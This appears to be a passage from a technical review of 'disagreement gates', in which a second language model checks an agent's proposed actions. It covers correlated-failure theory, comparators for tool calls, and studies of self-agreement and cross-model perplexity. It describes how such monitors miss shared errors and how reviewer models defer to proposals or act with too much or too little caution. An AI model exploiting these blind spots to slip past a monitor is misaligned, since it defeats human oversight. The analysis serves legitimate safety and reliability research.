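They imagine a population of all the programmers who might write a given program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of that population whose programs fail on x. Later authors call this the difficulty of x. If you pick two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)², because the two picks are independent. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. And the average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance:

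P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first part is what independence predicts. The variance is the excess, and it can't be negative.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are routine, and each model gets 1% of them wrong. The other 100 contain a trap, like the January copy in the backup example, and each model gets 41% of those wrong. Each model is then wrong on 9 + 41 = 50 requests, or 5%. If the two models' errors were independent across all requests, both would be wrong on 2.5 of the 1,000. If their errors are independent only within each type of request, both are wrong on about 16.9, made up of 0.1 routine requests and 100 × 0.41² = 16.8 traps. The difference, 14.4, is the variance of the difficulty (0.0144) times 1,000.

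Within each type of request, the models in this example fail independently, so knowing that one failed on a trap doesn't change the probability that the other did. Their failures are correlated only when you don't know the type, because a failure is then evidence that the request was a trap. Over all 1,000 requests, ρ is 0.30, the value in the worked example above.

These two models' errors would have a correlation of zero on a test set containing only traps or only routine requests, but 0.3 on the mixture an agent handles in use. A low ρ on a benchmark whose items are all equally difficult is therefore weak evidence that two models will fail independently in practice.

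Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent on average only if every input that can come up is equally hard. They thought this unlikely in most applications, and it is hard to imagine for an agent. They also show that a low failure rate doesn't make failures independent. In one of their illustrations, single programs fail on only two inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than 10% of the programs fail. If failures were independent, five programs taking a vote would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because the difficulty varies, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

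The effect can be much stronger when the difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which every possible program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, so all failures occur on the other 1%. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and both programs in a random pair fail on 0.37%. If failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0034%, about a hundredth of that. When one program fails, the second also fails almost two times out of three.

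These results are averages over random pairs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may share no failures even when shared failures are common in the population as a whole. In the missile experiment, version 8 would have made a nearly perfect pair with version 12 and a useless one with version 20. A company that buys two models therefore needs to know the probability that those two make the same mistake.

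### Models that find different inputs hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model both programs come from the same population and so face the same difficulties. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. Two teams may have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, and what is hard with method A may be easy with method B. Each method gets its own difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the chance of a joint failure becomes

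P(both fail) = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. In the example, this happens if the models tend to get different requests wrong. The acting model might get 41% wrong on 100 requests about backups, the checking model 41% wrong on a different 100 about payments, and each model 1% wrong on everything else. Each model is still wrong on 50 requests in 1,000, but both are wrong on an average of only 0.9, compared with 2.5 if their errors were independent and 16.9 in the original example.

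Language models fit this theory better than the programs it was written for. A program normally gives the same output for the same input, so estimating the difficulty of one input would take a large number of separately written programs, which Littlewood and colleagues thought impractical. But a language model may propose different actions when it gets the same request again, so running each model fifty times on a request gives a rough estimate of how hard the request is for that model. If the two models run in separate calls on identical context, their random variations are independent. The chance that both fail on a given request is then θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and the effect of everything the models have in common, including their training data, is in the covariance.

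Negative covariance occurs in practice, at least between individual faults. Bishop describes a follow-up to the English, Norwegian and Finnish reactor project in which researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs. For each pair of faults, they divided the actual rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative dependence, well beyond what chance could explain. In the strongly negative cases, one program's fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a 1 into a 0, so at least one of the two programs was always right.

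An agent could use a similar arrangement. An acting model whose only fault is deleting too much and a checking model whose only fault is deleting too little never make the same mistake. A gate built from them would catch every mistake but also hold many acceptable actions.

It would be unwise to count on a negative covariance for whole models, since a vague request is likely to be hard for both. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also treats a covariance that isn't negative as more likely, but adds that Eckhardt and Lee's result is then the worst case. This is because the product of any two numbers is at most the average of their squares, so θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) is at most the average of θ_A(x)² and θ_B(x)². A gate that runs both models therefore has no more joint errors than the average of a gate that runs model A twice and one that runs model B twice.

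Pairing two different models can still produce more joint errors than running the better one twice. If B finds the same requests hard as A but fails twice as often on each, pairing A with B produces twice as many joint errors as running A twice. But two runs of one model probably choose the same wrong action more often than two different models do, which raises m. The algebra doesn't determine which effect is larger.

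### Three or more models

A company might add a second checking model and let an action run only if all three proposals match. This gate can miss an error only when all three models are wrong, so the number that limits it is the *all-wrong rate*, the share of inputs on which every model in a group is wrong. With two models, the error rates and ρ determine this rate exactly. With three they don't, as Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves with a small constructed case. It amounts to two groups of models, each facing four equally common requests:

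| Request | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | None | A, B and C |

In both groups, every model is wrong on two of the four requests, and every pair is wrong together on exactly one. Independent errors would overlap this often on average, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But the all-wrong rate is 0% in the first group and 25% in the second, so no calculation based only on pairwise correlations could distinguish the two groups.

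Errors on half of all requests are unrealistic, but another of Chen's statistical models shows the same problem at lower rates. Suppose every model fails on the same 1% of requests, and each fails independently on 4% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on about 50 requests in 1,000. Two are wrong together on 11.6 and three on 10.1, and adding more models cannot bring this below 10. The second model therefore removes most of the errors that additional models could remove, and the third removes very few. An estimate of the joint error rate based on the correlation between pairs would keep falling towards zero as the group grew. Chen reports that such estimates were too low for a pool of 67 real models.

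Published correlations also come in two kinds. Some papers give the correlation between the columns of zeros and ones, which is the ρ in the joint error formula. Others give the *tetrachoric* correlation, which assumes that whether an answer is right or wrong depends on a hidden continuous quantity, such as how close the model came to failing, and estimates the correlation between the hidden quantities. On the same set of mathematics answers, Chen got an average of 0.53 for the first and 0.78 for the second. Using the second number in the formula would greatly exaggerate the overlap. Chen made the opposite mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, using the first kind in a calculation that needed the second, and overstated the gap between predicted and actual all-wrong rates more than tenfold.

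### What testing can establish

The direct way to measure how often a gate misses errors is to run it on many requests and have someone grade the actions it lets through. This works well for the gate in the worked example, which misses about 15 errors per 1,000 actions, because a sample of 2,000 actions would contain about 30 missed errors.

Rare errors are much harder to measure. If the true rate of missed errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the rate is below p, you need that chance to be at most 1%, which takes about 4.6/p requests without a miss. Littlewood and colleagues give 4,600 requests for a rate of one in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000. A company that wanted to be 99% confident of losing its database no more than once in a million actions would need to grade about 4.6 million actions and find no misses.

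Multiplying two models' failure rates gives the probability that both fail on the same request only if their errors are independent. If separate tests show that each model fails no more than once in 1,000 requests, independence would imply that both fail no more than once in a million. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) explains that confirming independence requires measuring how often the two fail together, which is so rare that it would take too many tests to measure.

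In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably not contain a single joint failure, and the testers would conclude that the programs were independent, underestimating the rate of joint failure by a factor of a thousand. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can never confirm independence where failures are rare, though they can refute it where failures are common.

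They were writing about aircraft controls, where designers want failure rates around one in a billion, and where waiting for even one failure could take a century with 10,000 copies running at once. Few companies need their agents to be that reliable, and a widely used agent builds up experience much faster than a flight computer on a test bench. But nobody checks most of the agent's actions for errors. When both models agree on a bad action, the system doesn't flag it, and people find the error only if someone notices the damage. The requests in a test must also resemble those the agent will meet later. A new release of either model makes much of the old evidence irrelevant, because retraining a model changes far more than fixing one line of code does. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating even an ordinary program as new after every correction, since a fix can introduce a fault worse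 than the one it removed.

### Contradictions as evidence of shared errors

Grading answers takes the most work, so Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to detect some shared errors without it. They use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." Each model judges each claim separately. A model that accepts both contradicts itself and has accepted a false claim. If two models do this on the same pair, they have made the same mistake, and we can tell without knowing which claim is false.

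The *consistency floor* is the share of pairs in which each model accepts both the true claim and the false one. The true rate of shared errors can't be below it. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while the true rate is 10%. In the other 4, both reject the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip, and someone who doesn't know which claim is true can't distinguish it from two models agreeing on the truth.

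They also prove that, without further assumptions, ungraded answers can't establish a higher minimum for the rate of shared errors. The lowest available upper limit is the share of pairs in which both models accept at least one of the same claims. If that happens in 90 of the 100 pairs, the rate of shared errors could be anywhere from 6% to 90%. The method can therefore prove that two models share errors, but it can never rule this out.

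How many shared errors the method finds depends on how readily the models say yes and how often they contradict themselves. In tests with 15 open-weight models, the floor at first accounted for 71–98% of the shared errors, largely because the models tended to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this, it accounted for 30–78%. On three of the four sets of claims, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the floor could certify 2–11%. The models answered yes or no immediately, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in those that had it. A model that rarely contradicts itself will have a floor near zero however many errors it shares, so the method may find fewer errors as models become more consistent.

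Applying the method to actions takes some care, because its guarantee holds only if exactly one claim in each pair is true. "Delete this file" and "keep this file" are not a valid pair if the engineer would have accepted either. The method works better on the facts behind an action. Before an agent deletes the backups, each model could judge, in separate calls, the claim that the nightly copies can restore the database without the January copy and the claim that they can't. If both models accept both claims, there is good reason to hold the deletion even though their proposals match. But if both models assume without checking that every nightly copy is complete, they will accept the first claim and reject the second, and the deletion will go ahead.

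## Deciding whether two proposed actions are the same

The catch rate in the last section depends on m, the chance that two wrong actions match, and the comparator helps determine m. A loose comparator can treat a bad deletion and a good one as the same action and let the bad one run. A strict comparator may hold an action because the two models wrote a date differently. Multiple-choice exams avoid this problem because two models that both answer B have given the same answer.

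How similar two commands look doesn't determine whether they do the same thing. Suppose the acting model lists fourteen nightly backups to delete by name, and the checking model writes one command that deletes every file more than thirty days old whose name begins with "nightly". If those are the same fourteen files, the proposals are equivalent, at least today. Now suppose both models call a clean-up tool with the same folder, the same thirty-day limit and the name of the January backup, which is the only full copy of the database. If one model enters that name under "exclude" and the other under "include", the calls differ by two letters, but only the second deletes that copy.

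### Matching the calls themselves

The simplest comparator requires both calls to have identical tool names and arguments. If both models are working with the same system, it almost never treats different actions as the same. Its weakness is false alarms, and *DelegationBench* shows how many there could be.

In one part of that study, ten models carried out tasks with simulated tools. They made 1,011 calls to the intended tool in scenarios where the text determined every argument. A rule requiring an exact match with the intended call accepted only 600 of them. Two reviewers from the benchmark's own lab then judged a sample of 200 calls, half of which the rule had accepted. Forty of the 200 came from a follow-up in which the user had already approved the action. The reviewers worked separately and didn't know which model had made a call or whether the rule had accepted it.

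Both reviewers judged all 100 calls accepted by exact matching equivalent to the intended action. Of the 100 rejected calls, one reviewer judged 88 equivalent and the other 92, so exact matching had mostly rejected calls for differences in format. Weighted to represent all 1,011 calls, their verdicts imply that 93.9% or 96.0% carried out the intended action, depending on the reviewer, compared with 59.3% by exact matching.

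A better comparator first *normalises* the calls, converting spacing, numbers and dates to a standard form. The normalised matcher in *DelegationBench* accepted 89.0% of the 1,011 calls, and in the reviewers' sample it accepted only calls they had judged equivalent. It recognised 93–95% of equivalent calls, while exact matching recognised about 60%. These figures somewhat overstate the matcher's performance because it was designed after the reviewers' results came in.

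In the worked example from the last section, both models are right on about 875 of 1,000 actions. Even if they always chose equivalent actions in those cases, at these rates exact matching would raise roughly 345 false alarms and normalised matching about 50 to 65.

Normalising can also go wrong. A rule that ignores capital letters will treat "Backups" and "backups" as the same folder, even on a system where they are different folders. And no formatting rule can show that fourteen file names and one search pattern select the same files. The reviewers disagreed about some calls that reworded a profile biography, so there may be no single standard for free text.

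Text similarity is a poor test of whether two actions are the same, as the "include" and "exclude" calls show. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with agents' written reasons for their verdicts. The software represented each text as a vector and accepted texts within about 37 degrees of a central one, but a tenth of the explanations from honest agents were at least 57 degrees from the centre. A tighter output format reduced this spread twenty-fold. This is a good reason to compare structured tool calls and leave out the models' explanations.

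### Comparing effects

A stronger comparator compares what the two actions would do, either by running each on a separate copy of the system or by predicting its results. For the backups, it would compare the two lists of remaining files. The fourteen names and the search pattern would then match, but the "include" and "exclude" calls would not.

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always do the same thing, and a shell command can contain a whole program. Running each proposed command on its own copy of the files avoids this problem, because only the effects on those files have to match. The comparator still needs rules for which differences to ignore. Log entries, timestamps and automatically generated identifiers will differ between two runs of the same command, and each could cause a false alarm.

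Effects outside the copy are harder to handle. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, describe a way to speed up agents by starting a predicted action early and keeping the result only if the real action is equivalent. They restrict this to actions the software can undo, and give deleting records and placing orders as examples of actions it would be harmful to start early. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) restricts it further, to a fixed list of actions that only read data. A gate is most useful for the actions these systems exclude.

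A company can copy a folder of backups fairly easily, but not a customer's inbox or a payment provider. For those, the comparator has to use a predicted effect, which may contain the same mistake as the proposal. If a model wrongly assumes that every nightly backup is complete, it will also predict that the database can be restored without the January one.

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, used language models to convert parts of an Oracle database for another system. When they checked 216 converted parts against the real Oracle database, they could show that 108 were correct, fewer than the conversion software had reported.

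### A language model as comparator

The most flexible way to compare two proposed actions is to have a language model read both and judge whether they are equivalent. The model can recognise that two differently worded emails make the same offer, which no formatting rule can do, but it can also miss a real match or treat different actions as equivalent.

In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong et al., 2026), GPT-4.1 labeled pairs of agent actions as equivalent, contradictory or somewhere in between. It labeled 97.6% of 1,602 pairs of identical tool calls equivalent and 2.3% contradictory, a mistake that a plain text comparison can't make. It also gave the contradictory label to 93.9% of 343 pairs that used the same tool with different arguments, and to all 695 pairs that used different tools.

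GPT-4.1's judgments matched a hand check on 29 of 30 pairs. Four other language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95–98% of pairs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because language models can share mistakes about equivalence as easily as other mistakes. A small model trained on ordinary sentence comparison agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 41.6%.

These results mostly show that GPT-4.1 can do what exact matching already does. The harder test is whether it would accept calls that differ only in form. In *DelegationBench*, about 90% of the sampled calls that used the right tool but failed the exact match were equivalent to the intended action, but GPT-4.1 accepted only 6.1% of pairs with different arguments. The two samples aren't comparable, because separate runs of an agent may have been trying to do different things. Still, it remains unclear how many harmless mismatches such a judge would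 accept.

A language model judging equivalence can also change its verdict when it sees the same item again. In the database work by Grynets and colleagues, one did so on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting that minimises randomness.

It therefore makes sense to run a normalised matcher first and send only the mismatches to a language model. The language model then cannot block identical calls, but it can still let a bad action through. In the worked example, the acting model alone is wrong on about 25 of 1,000 actions. If the language model judged the wrong action to be the same as the right one in 5% of those cases, it would let through about 1.3 more bad actions, on top of the 15 that the gate already misses.

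### Correct programs that disagree

Two fault-free programs can still give a comparator different outputs. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that this can happen whenever programs make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision.

Suppose two versions of a program delete old files when a disk is at least 90% full. One adds up the file sizes and gets 90.0001%. The other subtracts the free space from the total and, because it rounds at a different point, gets 89.9999%. The first deletes files and the second does nothing. The comparator could ignore the difference if it received the percentages, but it receives only the proposed actions. Rounding both figures to a whole percentage before the test only moves the boundary to 89.5%. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that nobody can guarantee consistent results from versions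 that make such comparisons.

Agents face a few literal thresholds like this. For example, whether a copy made thirty days ago at two in the morning is "older than thirty days" may depend on the time zone. But the more important threshold is usually how certain a model has to be before it acts without asking, and the two models have no shared number for comparing that certainty.

People also disagree about when an agent should act and when it should ask first. Three annotators labelled the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench* according to whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. They were unanimous on 79 and split two to one on 70. The annotator in the minority was not necessarily wrong, and neither is a checking model that proposes asking instead of acting.

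The wording of the question can also change a model's threshold for acting. *DelegationBench* gave each model the same decisions in five equivalent formats. Across formats, the share of cases where the model chose to act varied by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The format with the largest effect differed between models, so sending both models identical text doesn't ensure that they apply the same threshold.

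A written rule works better. When the correct decision followed from an explicit policy, the three models tested were right in 97–100% of cases. A company could tell both models to ask before deleting anything that nobody can restore, but the models would still have to notice that the January copy can't be restored.

### Several right actions

Sometimes two proposed actions are different but both acceptable. In an example from *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems*, one agent responds to a full disk by deleting a temporary folder and another by clearing a cache. The paper proposes that agents should agree on whether an action is acceptable, without having to choose the same one. This would prevent the gate from blocking acceptable actions just because they differ, but someone or something has to decide which actions are acceptable. If a model decides, the gate is relying on that model to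 review actions rather than just comparing proposals.

A gate can also reduce these false alarms by comparing more than a single step at a time. Abichandani and colleagues describe two runs of an agent, one that books a hotel and then a flight, and one that books the flight first. A step-by-step comparison counts two contradictions, even though both runs reach the same confirmation.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes several ways to compare whole runs. One divides the number of distinct action types that appear in both runs by the number that appear in either, so order and repetition don't matter. Another counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. The two travel plans contain the same three steps, so the first method gives a perfect score of 1. The second gives about 0.33 because two of the three positions differ.

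Order can matter a lot for the backups. One plan makes a fresh full copy of the database and then deletes the January copy, while the other deletes the January copy first. The plans are identical as sets of actions, but if the new copy fails, only the first plan leaves the company with a usable backup. These measures also compare only the types of actions, not their arguments, so deleting the January copy and deleting a redundant nightly copy count as the same step.

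Comparing end states ignores the steps taken to reach them. It would treat booking the hotel first and booking the flight first as the same, but it would also treat the two backup plans as the same if the new backup happened to succeed in the test. It also requires a copy of the system in which both agents can finish the task, which rules it out for much of what agents do.

Comparing single steps at least ensures that both models choose their next action from the same history. In full runs, an early difference over which file to open gives the models different histories for every later step. A reasonable compromise is to let harmless steps such as reading and searching go ahead, and to compare proposals only when the acting model's next step would change something.

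### How often models choose the same next action

Most measurements of how often two models propose the same action come from attempts to make agents faster. A small model predicts a larger model's next action so that the software can start it early. The prediction has to match what the larger model chooses, so the standard for agreement in these studies is about as strict as a gate's would be.

*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models predicted Qwen3-32B's next action after normalising the calls. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used exact matching, with 4-billion-parameter agents that answered search questions and handled simulated airline bookings.

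| Agent | Model predicting its next action | Same action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 2–25% across four benchmarks | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B, trained on the agent's choices | 64–75% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | The same model without reasoning | 42.5–85% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | 15% on search, 25% on bookings | *Speculate While You Reason* |
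| Qwen3-4B | The same model, predicting itself | 25% and 37% | *Speculate While You Reason* |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | 16% and 33% | *Speculate While You Reason* |
| Qwen3.5-4B | The same model, predicting itself | 27% and 44% | *Speculate While You Reason* |

These rates are low partly because the predicting models were small or had no time to reason. Most of the errors seem to be in the arguments. In *SPORK* (2026), Qwen3-32B predicted its own next tool call before reasoning. It named the right tool 75–99.6% of the time, depending on the benchmark, but got every argument right only 8–84% of the time. On one benchmark, the share of exactly right arguments rose from 7.6% at the start of its reasoning to 97.5% at the end. A checking model should therefore reason as fully as the acting model before proposing an action.

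Training greatly increased agreement in *LEAP*, so it could reduce false alarms. But a checking model trained to copy the acting model's choices would also learn to copy its mistakes, so the gate would catch fewer of them.

There is less evidence about models from different laboratories. Ye and colleagues found that GPT and Gemini models predicted 22–38% of the calls needed in a simulated shop, but the models also had to guess what the customer would say next. None of these experiments compared the next actions of two strong models from different laboratories after each had reasoned separately from the same information.

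*DelegationBench* allows a rough estimate of how often two models would both carry out the intended action. On average, the models it tested did so in about two-thirds of runs. In nearly all the others, they either called no tool, for instance because they asked a question, or called the right tool with materially different arguments. They used a different tool in only 5 of 1,435 runs. If two models each carry out the intended action two-thirds of the time, both do so in between one-third and two-thirds of runs. These tasks left little choice of tool, so the range could well be lower in ordinary work.

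### Judging a fixed action instead

The review design needs no comparator, because only one action is proposed. But seeing that action may sway the checking model in its favour, as happened with the exam questions described earlier.

Showing a model a proposed action may not always push it towards approval. *DelegationBench* gave models the same 48 scenarios twice, once with a proposed action to judge and once as a task to carry out. Every model asked the user less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in 4.2% of its own attempts. As a reviewer, a model might therefore hold actions that it would have taken itself.

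The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the proposal, because the response format also changed and only the judging task mentioned permission. A more controlled test, with three models and 48 new cases, found no clear effect from showing the proposed action. But those cases came with explicit rules, and the models made so few mistakes that an effect would have been hard to see. It is still unknown whether showing the action has an effect when requests are vague, which is where it matters most.

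Reviewers also make many mistakes unrelated to deference. When judging proposed actions, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of cases where most of the human annotators would not have. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in 20.2%, but it chose not to act in 29.0% of cases where most annotators would have acted. The annotators were three computer-science students, so these figures measure a difference in caution more than an error rate.

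It is more worrying for a gate if a reviewer overlooks the one argument that matters. Some pairs of *DelegationBench* scenarios differed mainly in whether the action could be undone, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. Models were less willing to take the irreversible action, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more often than any other model, yet its willingness to act didn't change in any of the 12 pairs in which one version was designed to make a mistake more serious.

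A reviewer that agrees with people overall can therefore still misjudge some kinds of cases. Before relying on a reviewer to protect its backups, a company could show it the "exclude" call and the "include" call in separate sessions and check whether its verdict changes.

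## How well disagreement detects wrong answers

Few researchers have measured how often disagreement between two models reveals a wrong action, but many have measured how often it reveals a wrong exam answer. Exam answers are easy to compare, so these results suggest how well a gate could work if its comparator were nearly perfect.

### From committees to repeated sampling

In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed *query by committee*, which uses disagreement between models to decide what a person should label next. Several models learn from the same labelled examples, then predict labels for new ones. The person labels the examples they disagree on most, because those should teach the models the most.

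Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced *deep ensembles* in 2017. The method trains several copies of one neural network on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and compares their predicted probabilities. When the copies' predictions differ, the training data was not enough to determine the answer.

Training a large language model several times would cost too much, so researchers began comparing repeated answers from a single model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Its *self-agreement* is the share of its answers that match the most common one.

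*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. A second, smaller model groups answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings.

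A disagreement gate is closer to the original committee, except that its members come from different developers and learned from different but overlapping data.

### Measuring a warning signal

Most of these methods give each answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong. The usual measure of how well a score works is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 1 if every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

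Suppose two wrong answers get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A simple gate has only two scores, match and mismatch. If it catches a share c of wrong answers and flags a share f of right ones, its AUROC is (1 + c − f)/2. The gate in the earlier worked example catches 70% of wrong actions and holds about 8% of right ones, which gives 0.81. A gate that catches 95% and holds 33% also gets 0.81, even though it lets through one-sixth as many wrong actions and holds about four times as many right ones. The AUROC also ignores how common errors are, so it doesn't show how many of the alarms will be real.

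### Why self-agreement misses confident errors

Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model always assumes the oldest backup is the least important, all ten runs will propose deleting the January copy.

Better statistical methods can't detect many more wrong answers from the pattern of agreement among one model's answers. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on graded answers to make the best possible use of this pattern, and the best existing methods already performed almost as well. Detecting more wrong answers requires information from another source, such as a second model.

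*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest study of these confident errors. It uses 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models, which 53 members of a graduate computer-science course collected by asking each question 50 times per run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

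Self-agreement predicted correctness, but only weakly. The rank correlation between the two was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. It was lowest for the largest model, gpt-4.1, on GPQA. That model agreed with itself at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On the same questions, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of self-agreement in 62% of results, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The two models were about equally accurate overall, so the larger one was mainly more consistent.

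Many of these errors recurred across different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran it, even though the students had written their own prompts. In a separate comparison, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the error rate of gpt-4.1-mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

Some of the apparent confidence was in an answer's position more than its content. When Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions, gpt-4.1 chose the same content on only 56% of them, and gpt-4.1-mini on 35%. A company could run a similar test on an agent by reordering the file listing and checking whether the agent's proposal changes.

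These models are much weaker than the current best, and a few GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key. Newer models will make fewer confident errors on such questions, but nothing in the results suggests that they would disagree with themselves when they make one.

### The check across providers

Ding also put 48 of the GPQA questions to three Claude models from Anthropic, and again the most consistent model was not the most accurate. Opus 4.7, the largest and most consistent, had at least 80% self-agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The error rate for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was 20%.

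The more useful comparison for a gate is between models from different companies. On 46 questions that both sets of runs covered, Ding counted how often gpt-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, and how often they chose the same wrong option in those cases. The expected share in the last column accounts for each model's preference for certain letters.

| Compared with gpt-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected by chance |
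|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The third column counts the errors that a comparison would have missed. In the main study, gpt-4.1 got about half of the GPQA questions wrong. If it also got about half of these 46 wrong, comparing it with Opus would have caught about three-quarters of its errors, and comparing it with either of the other two would have caught a little under 60%. These comparisons work much better than self-agreement, but they still miss many errors that two companies' models share, usually with high confidence from both.

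Ding rightly calls this check exploratory. It used only ten answers per question from each Claude model, with no control over how random those answers were and no way to switch off the models' internal reasoning. The result for Opus could be due to chance (p = 0.07). All four models got the same six questions wrong, but the answer key may be wrong on at least some of them. On one, every model chose D and the key gives B.

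### Scoring an answer by a second model's surprise

A second model can reveal an error without generating its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measure how unlikely the words in the first model's answer are according to the second model. In their example, Llama-3-8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B then processes the question and answer, and assigns "1942" a low probability given the text before it.

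The method has four steps:

1. The first model writes an answer, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word).
2. The checking model reads the question followed by that answer, in one pass.
3. At each position in the answer, the software records the probability that the checking model gave to the token that actually comes next.
4. It averages the logarithms of these probabilities and converts the average into a single score.

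The score is called *cross-model perplexity*:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here, x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the checking model's probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, the score is 5.2. If the last probability were 0.9 instead, the score would be 1.2.

The same pass also gives the *cross-model entropy*, which measures how evenly the checking model spreads its probability over all possible tokens, regardless of which token was written. It is high when the checking model makes no clear prediction.

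Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. They formed 14 or 15 pairs per test. Some pairs combined a tiny model with a larger one, and others combined two models of about the same size from different developers. The table gives the mean AUROC across pairs. The first column of results shows the usual single-model baseline, which uses the answering model's own entropy.

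| Test | Own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The second model helped most on MMLU, where cross-model perplexity beat the baseline in 12 of 15 pairs. OLMo-7B's own entropy did no better than chance there, with an AUROC of 0.50, but checking its answers with Qwen-7B gave 0.90. On trivia questions answered from memory, both cross-model scores did worse on average than the answering model's own entropy. The worst case was Mistral-7B checked by Qwen-7B on trivia questions that came with a source text. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.42 because Qwen-7B tended to assign higher perplexity to right answers than to wrong ones, while Mistral's own entropy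 scored 0.85.

Gorbett and Jana attribute this to those two models being almost equally accurate and probably having the same gaps in their knowledge. The method also penalises differences in wording. A checking model that would have written "the United Kingdom" may give "Britain" a low probability even though both are right.

On MMLU, the AUROC was almost unrelated to how much more accurate the checking model was than the answering model. On trivia with a source text, the AUROC rose with this accuracy gap (a correlation of 0.63), presumably because a model can't assign a low probability to a false fact unless it has learned the true one. The checking model was at least as accurate as the answering model in every pair, so the experiment can't show how well a less accurate one would perform.

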